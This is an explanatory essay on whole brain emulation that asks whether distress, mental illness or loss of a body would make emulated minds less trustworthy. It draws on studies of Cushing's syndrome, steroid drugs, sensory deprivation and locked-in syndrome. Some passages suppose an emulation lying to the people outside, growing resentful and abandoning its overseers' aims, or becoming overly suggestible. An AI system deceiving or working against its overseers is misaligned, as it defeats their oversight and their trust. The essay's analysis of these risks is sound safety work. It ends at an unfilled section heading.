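# Distress and breakdown in brain emulations, and whether they could still be trusted

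## What is a brain emulation, and why might one be trusted?

Whole brain emulation is a proposed technology for copying a mind into software. Engineers would scan one person's brain in fine detail, build a computer model from the scan and run the model. If they captured enough detail, the model would think and behave as that person would. The result is now usually called an emulation, though older writing calls it an "upload" or an "em". The person whose brain was scanned is its donor.

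Nobody has made an emulation of a human or any other mammal. Some of the interest in the idea comes from neuroscientists who would like a brain they can experiment on freely, and some from people who worry about advanced AI. An AI system built by other means may end up with goals that nobody chose, whereas an emulation would start with the goals of a human being. But it might also run at many times human speed, alone, without a body, as one of many copies that its operators could delete. With no emulation to observe, we can judge whether a mind with human motives would stay sane and cooperative in those conditions only by argument and by analogy with people in extreme conditions, and the case for trusting emulations has so far rested on argument.

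### What counts as an emulation

*Whole Brain Emulation* (Sandberg and Bostrom, 2008) describes the procedure that later surveys of the field start from. Technicians would preserve a brain with chemicals, slice it and image the slices, which would destroy the original. Software would then trace the cells and their connections in the images and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would run the model together with a simulated body and perhaps a simulated environment.

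Emulating a brain does not require understanding all of it. Sandberg and Bostrom argue that a database of the parts, plus the local rules for how each part changes from moment to moment, would be enough, and that the higher functions would emerge once the model ran. This makes safety harder to judge, because the builders might understand their emulation's workings no better than they understand a friend's brain. Their confidence in it would then have to come from existing knowledge of people.

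The word "emulation" comes from computer science, where a simulation reproduces a system's outward behaviour and an emulation also reproduces the internal causes of that behaviour. Suppose a brain's state x changes by a rule f that takes in the inputs I, so that x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)), and its outputs are O(t) = g(x(t)). A program with its own state X, update rule F and output rule G simulates the brain if it gives the same outputs, within some tolerance, when it starts near the brain's state and receives the same inputs. It emulates the brain if F is the same rule as f, apart from a relabelling of the states.

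*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference between imitation and emulation with a language model trained on someone's diary. The model may write just like the diarist, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably invent one, whereas a true emulation would retrieve the memory or report that there is none.

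Sandberg and Bostrom admit that the strict definition is too strong for brains, because even three neurons can behave chaotically, with tiny differences in the starting state growing into large ones. They suggest settling for a model whose errors are smaller than the brain's own noise. Such a model follows a course the donor might have taken, though not necessarily the one the donor would have taken. For the same reason, two copies (running instances) of one emulation would drift apart even before their experiences differed much.

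Success comes in levels, running from a list of parts to the survival of a person:

| Level | Name | What it takes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1a, 1b | Parts list, complete scan | An inventory of the brain's parts and a full high-resolution 3D scan |
| 2 | Brain database | A match between each scanned part and an object that software can run |
| 3 | Functional brain emulation | Activity typical of the species, such as a sleeping or waking state |
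| 4 | Species generic emulation | The full range of human behaviour and learning, without being anyone in particular |
| 5 | Individual emulation | More likeness to the donor's brain than to any other, with most of the donor's memories and skills |
| 6a | Social role-fit emulation | The ability to fill a human role, such as a job; at the limit, people who knew the donor cannot tell the difference |
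| 6b | Mind emulation | Conscious experience of the kind the donor's brain would have produced |
| 6c | Personal identity emulation | Being the donor, or a surviving continuation of the donor |

Levels 1 and 2 are milestones on the way to an emulation. Sandberg and Bostrom say little about levels 6a to 6c, which they consider poorly understood and hard to test. An interviewer for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) later used 6a as the working definition of "emulation" to set aside consciousness and identity. That definition also suits the question of trust, because overseers (the people who run, supervise or rely on emulations) need to know above all what an emulation will do.

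Reaching 6a would not settle whether an emulation is conscious. *Replication Ethics* (2017) argues that a working emulation need not be conscious unless one accepts functionalism, roughly the view that a mental state is whatever plays the right causal role. Even a conscious emulation need not be the same person as its donor.

### How far the work has got

In late 2026 the field is still near the bottom of that table. Zanichelli and colleagues found complete connectomes (maps of every neuron and the synapses between them) only for small animals such as the roundworm and the fruit fly. In mice, the largest densely mapped piece is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex with about 120,000 neurons. The wiring of larger models does not come from any one brain's connectome. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It's Wildly Realistic* describes a model of mouse cortex with nearly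 ten million neurons, which a team from the Allen Institute and several Japanese institutions based on general databases of cell types and connections and ran on the Fugaku supercomputer. The largest human-scale attempt, described in Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, came from Fudan University in 2024. It simulated all 86 billion neurons at 1/120 of real speed for about five minutes of brain time. The researchers extrapolated the wiring from an MRI scan and gave each neuron about 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts a human emulation "a few decades away", and a 2026 memo, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, predicts that other forms of AI will very probably match people first. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, current models also largely omit neuromodulation,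 the chemical signalling that changes how whole populations of neurons respond. Neuromodulation does much to regulate mood, so we can learn almost nothing about distress from today's models.

In March 2026 the chief executive of the startup Eon Systems, Andregg (2026), announced in *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly* that a model built from the fly connectome was controlling a simulated fly body with 91% "behavior accuracy". He admitted that the model had no traced motor neurons and could not form long-term memories. The bigger problem, which Preserving Hope's *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* explains, is that the brain model does not move the legs itself. Eon's software reads the activity of a few hand-picked neurons as orders such as "forward" or "turn left", and passes them to a controller that can already make the body walk. A simple script could have given the orders instead. Bing Wen Brunton's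 team at the University of Washington made much the same point by connecting a *worm's* connectome to a fly body and training the combination to walk. In The Transmitter's *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*, the neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga doubts that Eon's fly does better than a random network would, and Eon's head of engineering, Philip Shiu, concedes that it is "not a full blown copy of a fly". The Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* calls for a comparison between the model's internal activity and a living fly's, which Eon did not offer. On Sandberg and Bostrom's scale, Eon has a fly's brain database and perhaps a little of level 3.

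### Why people expect an emulation to be safer

Andregg's announcement also promised that a good upload of a human would be "aligned", with its donor's values and moral intuitions. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had made a more careful case for emulations in his book *Superintelligence* (2014). *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (Mineault, Zanichelli and colleagues, 2024) lists three reasons he gave for considering emulations a safer route than others to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people across most kinds of work.

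One reason an emulation might be trusted is that people have a lot of practice reasoning about other people, and an emulation could reason about them in return. Another is that a model derived from a human should have motives and values like a human's. A third is that outsiders could see emulation coming and prepare, because it is a brute-force method that needs enormous investment in recording and scanning. Other kinds of AI might speed up overnight after a single scientific insight.

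Mineault and colleagues find flaws in all three. People may not be able to reason about a mind that runs much faster than theirs. Human motives include aggression and the pursuit of power. Crude early simulations might help engineers build better ones, making progress faster than anyone forecast. They add, fairly, that emulations need only be safer than the alternatives to be worth having. The term "safety value" refers to how much using emulations in place of other advanced AI would lower the risk of catastrophe.

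The timing argument is about how the technology arrives, so it doesn't depend on an emulation's state of mind. The other two reasons are about the mind itself. One is that we can predict a human mind, and the other is that it shares human values. Either can hold without the other. A prison governor can predict a burglar quite well without sharing his values, and parents may share their values with a teenager whose behaviour they cannot predict. Prediction lets overseers place their checks where they will be needed. Shared values matter most when those checks stop working, for instance because the emulation has become more capable than the people checking it.

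Supporters usually argue that an emulation would share human values. According to *Uploading Brain into Computer* (2018), an emulation would begin with its donor's memories, personality and values intact, which makes the choice of the first donor very important. The *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018) reports Eth's suggestion that emulation is likely the best path to safe AGI, especially if the donors are particularly moral. *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment* (2025) describes a fictional case in which a laboratory sets out to emulate a human brain, and some people are reassured by humanity's "mostly non-catastrophic track record" of bringing up human brains to hold human values.

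That record includes wars, as Mineault and colleagues point out, and they doubt that picking an exemplary donor solves the problem, since a copy may contain errors and will receive different inputs from the original. A more basic difficulty is that the record describes people who have bodies and neighbours and live at the same speed as everyone else. *Whole brain emulation*, a profile from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, questions whether human motives would survive in a "weird, alien digital environment". The literature review similarly suggests that an emulated brain may be less moral than the physical one because its surroundings and abilities are so different. Both grounds for trust are vulnerable here, because we predict people well in the sort of circumstances where we have watched them, and we have never watched anyone live as an emulation.

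### The argument from distress

A more specific worry about an emulation's surroundings is that they might cause it distress, which could make it less trustworthy. "Distress" here means a state that plays the same role in an emulation's mind as suffering, fear or despair does in a person's, whether or not the emulation feels it.

1. An emulation that keeps human motives keeps the human liability to distress.
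2. Its conditions of life would cause distress.
3. Distress damages conduct.
4. Nobody can prevent the distress without weakening the reasons for trust.
5. So emulations lose some or all of their safety value.

Step 1 relies on the supporters' own premise that a scan would be faithful. If it is faithful enough to carry over loyalty and conscience, it is hard to see why it would leave out loneliness and dread. One reply is to copy only the good parts, and Mineault and colleagues prefer a selective approach, in which researchers find and reproduce the brain's useful properties. But this would produce a new kind of AI, and people would not have the long experience with it that makes a whole human mind seem predictable.

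The 2026 memo suggests that an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning and long-term change would still be recognisable but altered in personality and emotional regulation, much as chronic drug exposure alters a person. These problems would add to the vulnerability that, according to Step 1, even a perfect copy would have.

Step 2 depends on how overseers treat emulations. The economist Robin Hanson and the researcher Carl Shulman have both described worlds that rely on copying and deleting emulations, but overseers don't have to build one. Step 3 covers two kinds of damage, breakdown and resentment. Breakdown is the loss of stable thought, mood or conduct, and it mainly makes a mind harder to predict. Resentment is a lasting grievance against whoever is responsible for one's treatment. A resentful mind can stay lucid and predictable but stop sharing its overseers' aims. The evidence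 for both steps must come from analogy with people, because only people have been through anything comparable.

The argument depends most on step 4, which also looks the easiest to attack. Editing a brain until it no longer minds deletion plainly makes it less familiar, but giving an emulation company, a virtual body and an ordinary pace of life does not. If those were enough to keep it well, the argument would fail. The conclusion is also a matter of degree. An emulation that sometimes breaks down might still be safer than an AI whose goals nobody knows, so it is much easier to show that breakdowns remove some of the safety value than that they remove all of it.

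Emulations may or may not be sentient (able to have experiences that feel good or bad). The questions in steps 1 to 3 can be asked either way, because Sandberg and Bostrom hold that emulation up to level 6a depends on no strong metaphysical assumptions, and conduct depends on what happens at that level and below. Readers who think emulations would have feelings can take the steps to be about felt distress, and will see a moral problem as well as a safety one. Readers who think emulations would feel nothing still have to ask how they would behave. If the donor would have started lying to the people outside after what seemed like a year alone, a faithful emulation would probably lie to them too.

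## Would a copied brain inherit the human liability to mental illness?

The argument from distress starts with the claim that a faithful emulation would keep the human liability to distress along with the human motives. Krzanowski and Krzanowski (2023), a philosopher and a psychiatrist, give the fullest defence of that claim in *Does whole brain emulation entail the emulation of mental disorders?* They deal with mental disorders, which they define, following the American Psychiatric Association, as clinically significant disturbances of thought, emotion or behaviour that reflect some underlying dysfunction. They assume a healthy donor, since a copy of an ill brain would obviously be ill.

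1. Everything the mind does is the work of the brain.
2. Human brains are prone to mental disorders.
3. An emulation of an individual's brain replicates what that brain does.
4. So the emulation is as prone to mental disorders as the original.

The argument relies on definitions and offers no evidence about emulations. Krzanowski and Krzanowski consider it sound if Sandberg and Bostrom are right about what an emulation is and someone can eventually build one. Premise 1 is a working assumption of the whole field. Some philosophers reject it because they think the mind depends on the whole body, but they would also doubt that a brain emulation could have a mind.

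A brain following its ordinary rules can become depressed, and an emulation follows the same rules. A run of experiences that would tip the donor into depression would be about as likely to tip the emulation. This supports premise 3, which looks weaker at first because a disorder is a failure of function, and a builder might hope to copy the functions without the failures.

Krzanowski and Krzanowski call premise 2 self-evident and cite figures from the National Alliance on Mental Illness, an American advocacy group, that 21% of US adults had a mental illness in 2020 and 5.6% had a serious one. The latest official figures are close. SAMHSA (2026), the US government's agency for mental health and addiction, surveyed more than 60,000 people in 2025 and estimated that 20.6% of adults (54.6 million) had a mental illness in the past year and 6.9% (18.2 million) had a serious one.

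The apparent rise in serious illness may not be real. SAMHSA's *2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health (NSDUH) Releases* warns against combining the new data with data from 2020 or earlier, and explains that the agency has changed its statistical model for estimating mental illness. Before that change, NACo, the association of US county governments, reported the 2024 rates as 23.4% for any mental illness and 5.6% for serious illness. SAMHSA's *Release of the 2025 National Survey on Drug Use and Health* (2026) uses the new model and shows a steady rate of any mental illness from 2021 to 2025, so most of the drop from 23.4% to 20.6% presumably comes from the change in method. The rate varied much more with age, at 28.6% among people aged 18 to 25 and 12.8% among those aged 50 or older.

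These figures show that mental illness is common, but not that every human brain is susceptible to it. They would be the same if a fifth of people were susceptible and everyone else was immune. They also cover a year of ordinary life, which an emulation running at a hundred times human speed would experience in under four days.

### From a capacity to a rate

The usual account of why some people become mentally ill and others do not is the stress-vulnerability model, which the psychologists J. Zubin and B. Spring proposed in 1977 to explain schizophrenia. According to *Using Crisis Theory in Dealing With Severe Mental Illness*, everyone has some degree of vulnerability, and psychiatrists have since extended the model to other disorders. *The Role of Trauma and Stressful Life Events* presents vulnerability as a threshold. An episode of illness becomes likely when the load of stress on a person,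 S, exceeds the most that the person can bear, θ. If the model is right, premise 2 holds for every brain, because everyone has a threshold.

The argument shows that emulations could become mentally ill, but not how many would. A perfect scan would copy θ as it stood on the day of the scan, but not S, which would depend on how the overseers ran the emulation. A sturdy donor's emulation might therefore break down in harsh conditions, while a fragile donor's might stay well in gentle ones.

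*The Vulnerability-Stress-Model* criticizes the model for treating the individual as faulty, and other critics say it leaves out resilience. *The ontology of mental health disorders* describes vulnerability as a changing profile, partly psychological and social. If so, θ would change with experience, and copies of one donor could come to differ in how much stress they can tolerate. *Stress and Internalizing Problems in Adolescents* describes a more hopeful view, differential susceptibility, which holds that the people most harmed by bad surroundings may also gain most from good ones. A sensitive donor's emulation might then do unusually well under kind treatment. Differential susceptibility and the vulnerability-stress model both predict trouble under high or chronic stress.

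Twin studies help show how far the genes a person starts with determine whether they develop a mental illness. Identical twins share all their genes and fraternal twins about half, while both kinds usually share a home. If identical twins share an illness more often than fraternal twins do, genes are the most likely reason. *Detection of Morphological Abnormalities in Schizophrenia* reports that when one identical twin has schizophrenia, the other does in 41% to 65% of cases, against 0% to 28% for fraternal twins. *Concordance of positive, negative and disorganised psychotic syndromes in five twin samples* gives 37.7% to 41.4% for identical twins, using a narrow definition based on symptoms such as hallucinations and delusions.

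The same research puts the heritability of schizophrenia at around 81%, which can look inconsistent with those numbers. But heritability is the share of the variation in liability across a population that genetic differences account for, not the chance that a person with the relevant genes will fall ill. In one study of identical twins where only one twin had schizophrenia, the healthy twins' children faced about the same risk as the ill twins' children, which suggests that the healthy twins had carried the liability and passed it on without becoming ill.

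An emulation resembles its donor much more closely than one twin resembles another, because it starts with the donor's memories, habits and connections between neurons. Two copies running in the same conditions would differ only through noise, so if one became ill, the other would probably be more likely to become ill than a twin would. That raises the danger of correlated failure, in which many copies fail together because they share a weakness. This is an inference from the twin evidence, and nobody has measured it.

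### Errors in the copy

Everything so far assumes a perfect copy. Krzanowski and Krzanowski point out that an emulation, like everything people build, would have flaws, and that some of these might count as mental disorders. They don't pursue the point. Hanson (1994) had already predicted in *If Uploads Come First* that most "proto-uploads", meaning emulations that were not quite good enough, would "go crazy or attempt suicide". He gave the hormonal regulation of emotion as an example of what their builders might get wrong.

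Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, imagined experimenters altering an emulation's software to mimic drugs, neurosurgery or genetic changes, in the hope of getting a more productive worker. He expected most of these experiments to leave the emulation cognitively impaired or mentally ill. Accidental errors are unlikely to turn out better than deliberate changes. Shulman also worried that fierce competition would push operators to adopt changes that raised both output and the risk of insanity, so some of the damage might not be accidental.

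Hanson and Shulman each make the point in a sentence or so, without evidence. Most random changes to a working brain plausibly make it worse, but people also cope with a good deal of interference, including alcohol, lost sleep and old age. The harm from an error must depend on its size and on which system it affects.

Errors in the copy also differ from inherited weaknesses. If an error comes from the software, it will affect every emulation that runs on that software, so choosing a stable donor would not remove it.

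### A small error in stress hormones

Hanson's example is useful because doctors have seen what happens to people when hormonal regulation goes wrong. Under stress, the hypothalamus, at the base of the brain, signals the pituitary gland, which releases a hormone called ACTH. ACTH makes the adrenal glands, above the kidneys, release cortisol. Cortisol travels back to the brain and pituitary, where it weakens the original signal. A brain scan would not include the adrenal glands, so the builders would have to write part of this loop themselves.

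A toy model illustrates the effect of a modest error. Let S again be the stress load, g the strength of the feedback and C the cortisol level. In units where C equals the signal left after feedback, C = S − gC, so C = S/(1 + g). Suppose the donor's g is 4, so that C is 0.2S. If the builders make the feedback a quarter too weak, g is 3 and C is 0.25S. The emulation would have 25% more cortisol than its donor at every level of stress, for as long as it ran.

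People with Cushing's syndrome have too much cortisol for months or years, usually because a pituitary tumour keeps releasing ACTH. *Neuropsychiatric disorders in Cushing's syndrome* (Pivonello, Simeoli and colleagues, 2015) combines seven studies in which 281 of 490 patients (57%) had major depression. It also reports irritability in up to 86% of patients, suicidal thoughts in 17% and suicide attempts in 5%. *Changes in Body Image and Pain in Patients with Cushing Syndrome* found depression in 44% of 90 patients in a German registry.

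Cortisol may not explain all of the depression in Cushing's. Depressed patients in the German registry did not differ biochemically from the others, but those with persistent depression had more pain and worse body image. *Steroid alterations in Cushing's disease persist after remission* (Burhan, Akpinar and colleagues, 2026) found no correlation between mood scores and cortisol in 37 patients, but the study excluded anyone with a psychiatric disorder, which would make a correlation harder to find. An older study that Pivonello and colleagues describe, however, found that depression lifted as cortisol fell. If pain and a changed body cause some of the depression, an emulation with the same hormonal error might escape that part.

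Steroid drugs such as prednisone act on the same receptors as cortisol, and doctors prescribe them so widely that much larger studies are possible. *Neuropsychiatric Adverse Effects of Synthetic Glucocorticoids* (Koning, van der Meulen and colleagues, 2023) pooled 49 studies and found depression in 22% of users, delirium in 16% and mania in 11%. The margins of error are wide (2% to 46% for mania), and 25 of the 31 cohort studies had a high risk of bias. Many of the patients had illnesses that could have made them depressed anyway.

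Lagerberg, Gustafsson and colleagues (2025), in *Oral glucocorticoids and the risk of psychiatric and suicidal behaviour outcomes*, dealt with part of this problem by comparing people with themselves. They followed 1.1 million Swedes who had taken oral steroids and counted their unplanned visits to specialist psychiatric care. The rate of visits was 8% higher for depression and 25% higher for anxiety during treatment than outside it, with no clear increase in suicidal behaviour. When they compared different people with each other instead, the increase for anxiety was 70%, so much of the apparent harm in studies that make this kind of comparison probably comes from differences between the patients. But the Swedish study counted only cases serious enough to reach a specialist, so it would have missed people with milder distress.

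Cushing's syndrome is probably the closer analogy for a fault in an emulation, because a software fault would persist, whereas a course of steroids usually ends. But the evidence doesn't support Hanson's "most", since most Cushing's patients neither lost their minds nor attempted suicide. Suicidal thoughts were reported in 17% of them, well above the 5.3% of US adults who reported serious ones in SAMHSA's survey, although the two figures may cover different periods. Hanson might still be right about cruder emulations, in which dozens of systems are faulty at once. Human patients tell us little about those, because people with that much wrong with their brains would rarely survive.

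Leaving cortisol out altogether might not be safer. Some patients have more panic attacks and suicidal thoughts after treatment lowers their cortisol, according to Pivonello and colleagues. Koning and colleagues describe two theories of how steroid drugs do harm. In one, the drugs activate a particular receptor too much, especially during the hours when cortisol is naturally low. In the other, they suppress the body's own cortisol, which leaves a different receptor with too little. So an emulation with the right average cortisol level could still have the wrong daily rhythm.

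### What a test could find

Overseers could check some of this before relying on an emulation. Doctors test for Cushing's by giving the patient dexamethasone, a synthetic steroid that should make cortisol fall. Among the patients of Burhan and colleagues, median cortisol after the dose was 6.5 micrograms per decilitre in those with active disease and 0.8 in those in remission. Overseers could give the donor this test before the scan and compare the result with that of a simulated version run on the emulation. They could also monitor the simulated hormone levels directly and continuously.

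They could also watch its behaviour. Shulman suggested checking emulations' loyalty with exhaustive psychological tests, staged situations and direct observation of the software, and they could use the same methods to look for illness. A few weeks of this would catch many of the quick reactions. Irritability is often the first symptom of Cushing's, and the Swedes' risk of anxiety and bipolar disorder was highest in the first fortnight of treatment.

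Slower or less obvious problems would be easier to miss. Low mood in Cushing's usually lasts a day or two at a time, so a single interview might fall on a good day, and patients often play down suicidal thoughts. A minority start out restless, ambitious and in high spirits, which testers who wanted a hard worker could mistake for success. *Cushing's Syndrome Presenting with Depression as the Initial Manifestation* describes a woman whose doctors treated her for depression and anxiety for 18 months before anyone found the tumour on her adrenal gland. Overseers could similarly spend a long time treating an emulation's unhappiness when the cause was a bug.

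If a bug made an emulation ill and its operators found it, they could fix it and start again from the original scan, which no doctor can do for a patient. A copy that had already run with the fault for a long time might be harder to help. People with Cushing's syndrome, which is caused by too much cortisol, often have symptoms that persist after their cortisol returns to normal, and a faithful emulation might also still have symptoms after the bug was fixed.

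A liability inherited from the donor is harder to test for than a software fault. If an emulation stays healthy under a given level of stress, testers learn only that its threshold is higher, and to find the threshold they would have to push the emulation past it. Testers could try to estimate the rate of illness by running many copies. As a rule of thumb, if n independent years of life pass without an episode, we can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 3/n a year, so three hundred healthy years would put it below about 1%. But three hundred copies of one donor, each living through the same test year, are far from independent. To learn much about the rate, the testers would have to vary the conditions and make some of them as bad as anything the emulation would later face.

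## Could a mind stay sane without a body?

Testers would have to vary how much of a body the emulation has, among other conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom's procedure includes a simulated body, but a good one would take effort to build, and an operator who wanted only written answers might leave most of it out.

Suppose again that a brain's next state depends on its current state and its inputs. Some inputs come from the outside world through the senses, and others come from inside the body, such as heartbeat, breathing, hunger and hormones. The brain's outputs also affect its later inputs, since a person who turns their head sees something new. An emulation with no body would lose the outside signals, the inside signals and the power to act. Nobody has lost all three and described it, but many people have lost one or two, so the evidence is mostly by analogy.

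| Situation | Outside signals | Power to act | Inside signals |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sensory deprivation experiment | Little or no variation | Restricted | Intact |
| Locked-in syndrome | Mostly intact | Almost none | Mostly intact |
| High spinal cord injury | No feeling below the injury | Restricted | Partly lost |
| Emulation with no body | None | None | None, or whatever the software supplies |

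### Why Hanson and Dourado expected madness

Hanson predicted in 1994 that even a well-made emulation would probably go mad or attempt suicide if it had no connection to the world. But he thought that with only "very crude fingers and eyes or ears" it might find life worth living and do useful work, such as writing novels or doing mathematics. Better robot bodies or virtual reality would let it do most jobs and miss its old body much less.

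Eli Dourado, a former student of Hanson's, argues in *Disembodied paleolithic minds will go crazy* that this would not be enough. He says that human minds suit the life of Palaeolithic foragers and that modern life already makes many people ill, with 15% of people in developed countries severely depressed. Living without a body would be a much bigger change than moving from foraging to office work. Builders could imitate some of the signals a brain is adapted to, such as those from a forager's diet, sunlight and exercise, but for every factor they controlled there would be "perhaps thousands" they had never considered. He concludes that emulations would almost certainly go insane, and that instead of getting cheap labour we would watch a human mind fall apart.

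Dourado's figure for depression looks high compared with official US estimates for all serious mental illness, though the two may not measure the same thing. Even if he is right, 85% of people are not severely depressed, despite living in surroundings their Palaeolithic ancestors never encountered, so a large change of surroundings evidently doesn't have to drive most minds mad. We can't learn much from the number of missing factors unless we also know how much each one matters.

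Builders might not need to think of every factor. Almost everything in the environment that affects the brain does so through the nerves or the blood. Sunlight, for instance, acts through the eyes and through chemicals that the skin makes. Researchers could record what the nerves and blood normally carry to the brain in living people without knowing what in the environment caused it. That would replace Dourado's open-ended list with a fixed set of nerve fibres and a long but finite list of substances.

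Nobody seems to have answered Dourado directly, but Hanson has made a similar point about the nerves. He told the journalist John Horgan, in *When Simulations Replace Reality*, that engineers have already built working replacements for many of the organs that exchange signals with the brain. Lee, in *Reply to Hanson on Brain Emulation*, quotes him on the 200,000 people who by then had artificial ears. Their brains cope with a rough imitation of the signal a healthy ear sends. But artificial ears are no evidence about the blood, where Dourado's objection is much stronger.

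### Losing the senses

In 1951 psychologists at McGill University in Montreal began studying what happens to people who have almost nothing to see, hear or touch. In one experiment (Bexton, Heron and Scott, 1954), volunteers lay on a bed in a small cubicle for as long as they were willing. They wore translucent goggles and cardboard cuffs that reached past their fingertips, and heard little except a fan. They had trouble concentrating, did worse on mental tests and lost track of where they were and what time it was. Many saw things that were not there. *The pathology of boredom* (Heron, 1957) also reported childish emotional responses and altered brain waves.

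Doane's follow-up, *Changes in Visual Function with Perceptual Isolation* (1955), gives a better idea of how common the hallucinations were. He paid 13 male students twenty dollars a day to spend three to six days in the cubicle, and nine reported hallucinations. These ranged from streaks of light and wallpaper patterns to animals, ships and printed words. All nine said they had never seen such things before while fully awake.

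The McGill students had plenty of light and noise, but neither ever changed. Doane's explanation was that perception depends on varied, patterned input, and that brain cells deprived of it become oversensitive and begin to produce their own activity. He drew on older medical evidence, including patients who became delirious when doctors bandaged their eyes after cataract surgery. He also cited a compilation of 1,576 amputations in which nearly 93% of patients later felt the missing limb. If Doane is right, a constant signal would do little to help an emulation, and an emulation with no body would probably feel a phantom one. The phantom might also hurt. When Doane wrote, some estimates put the share of phantom limbs that are painful as high as 75%, though others were much lower.

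Many psychiatrists took the early results at face value. An article in the *American Journal of Psychiatry*, *Sensory Deprivation*, said that mental stability clearly depends on adequate perceptual contact with the outside world. But the experimenters had given participants good reason to expect something terrible, by offering them panic buttons and asking them to sign alarming release forms.

Orne and Scheibe (1964) tested how much effect those cues had without any deprivation. They put 20 male students, one at a time, in a well-lit room for four hours with a desk, two comfortable chairs, a sandwich and some optional sums. The students could hear footsteps, cars and birdsong. For ten of them, the experimenter wore a white coat, took a medical history beside a tray of drugs labelled "Emergency Tray", had them sign a release form and showed them a red button marked "Emergency Alarm". He told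 the other ten that they were a control group. Both groups heard the same list of odd experiences to look out for.

The students who had seen the alarm button did worse than the controls on 13 of 14 measures, taken from tests that earlier researchers had used to detect the effects of deprivation. Some saw the walls waver or the objects on the desk move. Most grew restless after the first hour, and the experimenter thought they looked almost as if they were being tortured. One pressed the button and gave "disorganization of senses" as a reason.

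Only six of the study's 14 differences were statistically significant, even at a lenient 10% threshold, and the experimenter knew which group each student was in when he judged their behaviour. Orne and Scheibe also say that their data are not evidence about the effects of real deprivation. But they doubt that the students were pretending, and think the cues probably made them uncomfortable.

This matters for emulations because one whose donor had read Hanson or Dourado would wake up expecting to go mad. Close monitoring might make it worse. One of Orne and Scheibe's students asked, if the researchers didn't expect anything unusual, "why were you looking and listening?" An emulation repeatedly tested for signs of breakdown could reasonably suspect that its overseers expected one.

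Real deprivation is still hard to bear. In a much larger study for the US Army, *Experimental Studies of Sensory Deprivation and Social Isolation*, Myers, Murphy and colleagues (1966) randomly chose 176 of 401 volunteer soldiers to spend four days alone in dark, soundproof cubicles. Another 176 served as controls and lived almost normally on the base. More than a third of the isolated soldiers asked to come out early. All found it unpleasant, and some became convinced that someone was hiding in the room. Half would have volunteered again, compared with seven in eight of the controls.

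Some of the results were less alarming. The isolated soldiers did worse than the controls on complex mental tasks but better on simple ones, such as staying alert for sounds. The controls had visions just as often and as vividly after a brief spell in the dark, so the visions did not depend on days of isolation. But the soldiers had passed a psychiatric screening, and those who volunteered seemed even more stable than those who declined. They also knew they would be out within four days.

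More recent experiments have been much shorter. *Psychotic-Like Experiences and Their Cognitive Appraisal Under Short-Term Sensory Deprivation* (Daniel, Lovatt and Mason, 2014) compared 36 people in ordinary conditions, in a secluded office and in a space without light or sound. Distorted perceptions and loss of pleasure increased slightly in the office and further in the dark. Orne and Scheibe used a room similar to the office, so the further increase in the dark suggests that deprivation has some effect of its own, although the participants knew which room they were in. Mind Hacks' *Hallucinations in sensory deprivation after 15 minutes* (2009) points out that researchers were still giving people panic buttons 45 years after Orne and Scheibe's warning.

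In Daniel and colleagues' study, people who already tended to hallucinate had the most distortions. *Predicting Psychotic-Like Experiences during Sensory Deprivation* also found that this tendency best predicted who would have such experiences, and that anxiety predicted them too. How an emulation reacted to poor sensory input would therefore depend partly on the donor.

Restricted stimulation can even be pleasant. Barabasz, Barabasz and O'Neill (1991) remarked in *Effects of experimental context, demand characteristics, and situational cues* that it had come to be widely regarded as beneficial, and people now pay to float in warm salt water in the dark for about an hour. But they choose to float, expect to enjoy it and can get out, so their experience is poor evidence about an emulation that might have none of these advantages for years.

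The cubicle studies are better evidence of distress than of breakdown, but they also bear on trust. *Psychological factors in exceptional, extreme and torturous environments* reports that up to seven days of deprivation made people more suggestible, and Myers and colleagues found their soldiers easier to influence. An emulation with one text channel to the outside might be too ready to believe whoever was typing.

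### Losing the power to act

People with locked-in syndrome, usually after a stroke in the brainstem, are conscious but can hardly move or speak. Many communicate by blinking or moving their eyes up and down. To an outsider, this may look like the nearest human equivalent of a mind without a body.

*A survey on self-assessed well-being in a cohort of chronic locked-in syndrome* (Bruno, Bernheim and colleagues, 2011) was the largest survey of these patients up to that time. Bruno and colleagues invited 168 members of a French patients' association to fill in a questionnaire with a helper. The patients rated their well-being from −5 to +5, where +5 meant the best period of their life before the syndrome and −5 the worst period they had ever had. Of the 65 who gave usable answers, 47 (72%) rated themselves at 0 or above, which Bruno and colleagues counted as happy. The median rating was +3 among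 the happy patients and −4 among the 18 unhappy ones.

Between 28% and 89% of all members were happy, depending on how the other 103 patients felt. Bruno and colleagues suspect that the patients who didn't reply may have been the worst off. Patients who replied but skipped the questions on well-being had more pain than those who answered them. Some patients may also have overstated their happiness to the helper writing down their answers. Patients may instead have rated the present too low if they remembered their past as better than it was.

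Even among the happy patients, only about half wanted doctors to resuscitate them if their heart stopped, compared with 14% of the unhappy ones. Four of the 59 patients who answered a question on euthanasia wanted it.

The patients who had been locked in longest tended to be happier. They may have adapted, or the unhappy ones may have died sooner. Following the same people over time can help distinguish these explanations. For *Quality of life in patients with locked-in syndrome* (2015), Rousseau, Baumstarck and colleagues surveyed 39 patients in 2007 and again in 2013. According to *Residual Cognitive Capacities in Patients With Cognitive Motor Dissociation*, nearly 75% reported a stable or better quality of life, and the severity of a patient's disability at the start didn't predict their quality of life at the end. These results leave out anyone who died between the two surveys.

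These results give us reason to doubt our intuitions. In *Understanding the Psychological Well-being of Patients With Locked-in Syndrome*, Yoshiki, Morimoto and Urayama (2023) note that patients rate their lives more highly than carers and relatives assume. If people who see the patients every day underestimate this, Hanson and Dourado could easily have made the same mistake about emulations.

But most of Bruno and colleagues' patients were still in contact with the world. They could see and hear, 64% lived at home, and 55% had recovered some speech. Those who had recovered speech tended to be happier. An emulation with no outputs is more like a patient with total locked-in syndrome, who can't even move their eyes. Those patients can't answer a questionnaire, so we don't know whether they adapt too. The survey does suggest that a person can live with very little power to act if they have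 full senses, company and some way to communicate.

### Losing the signals from inside the body

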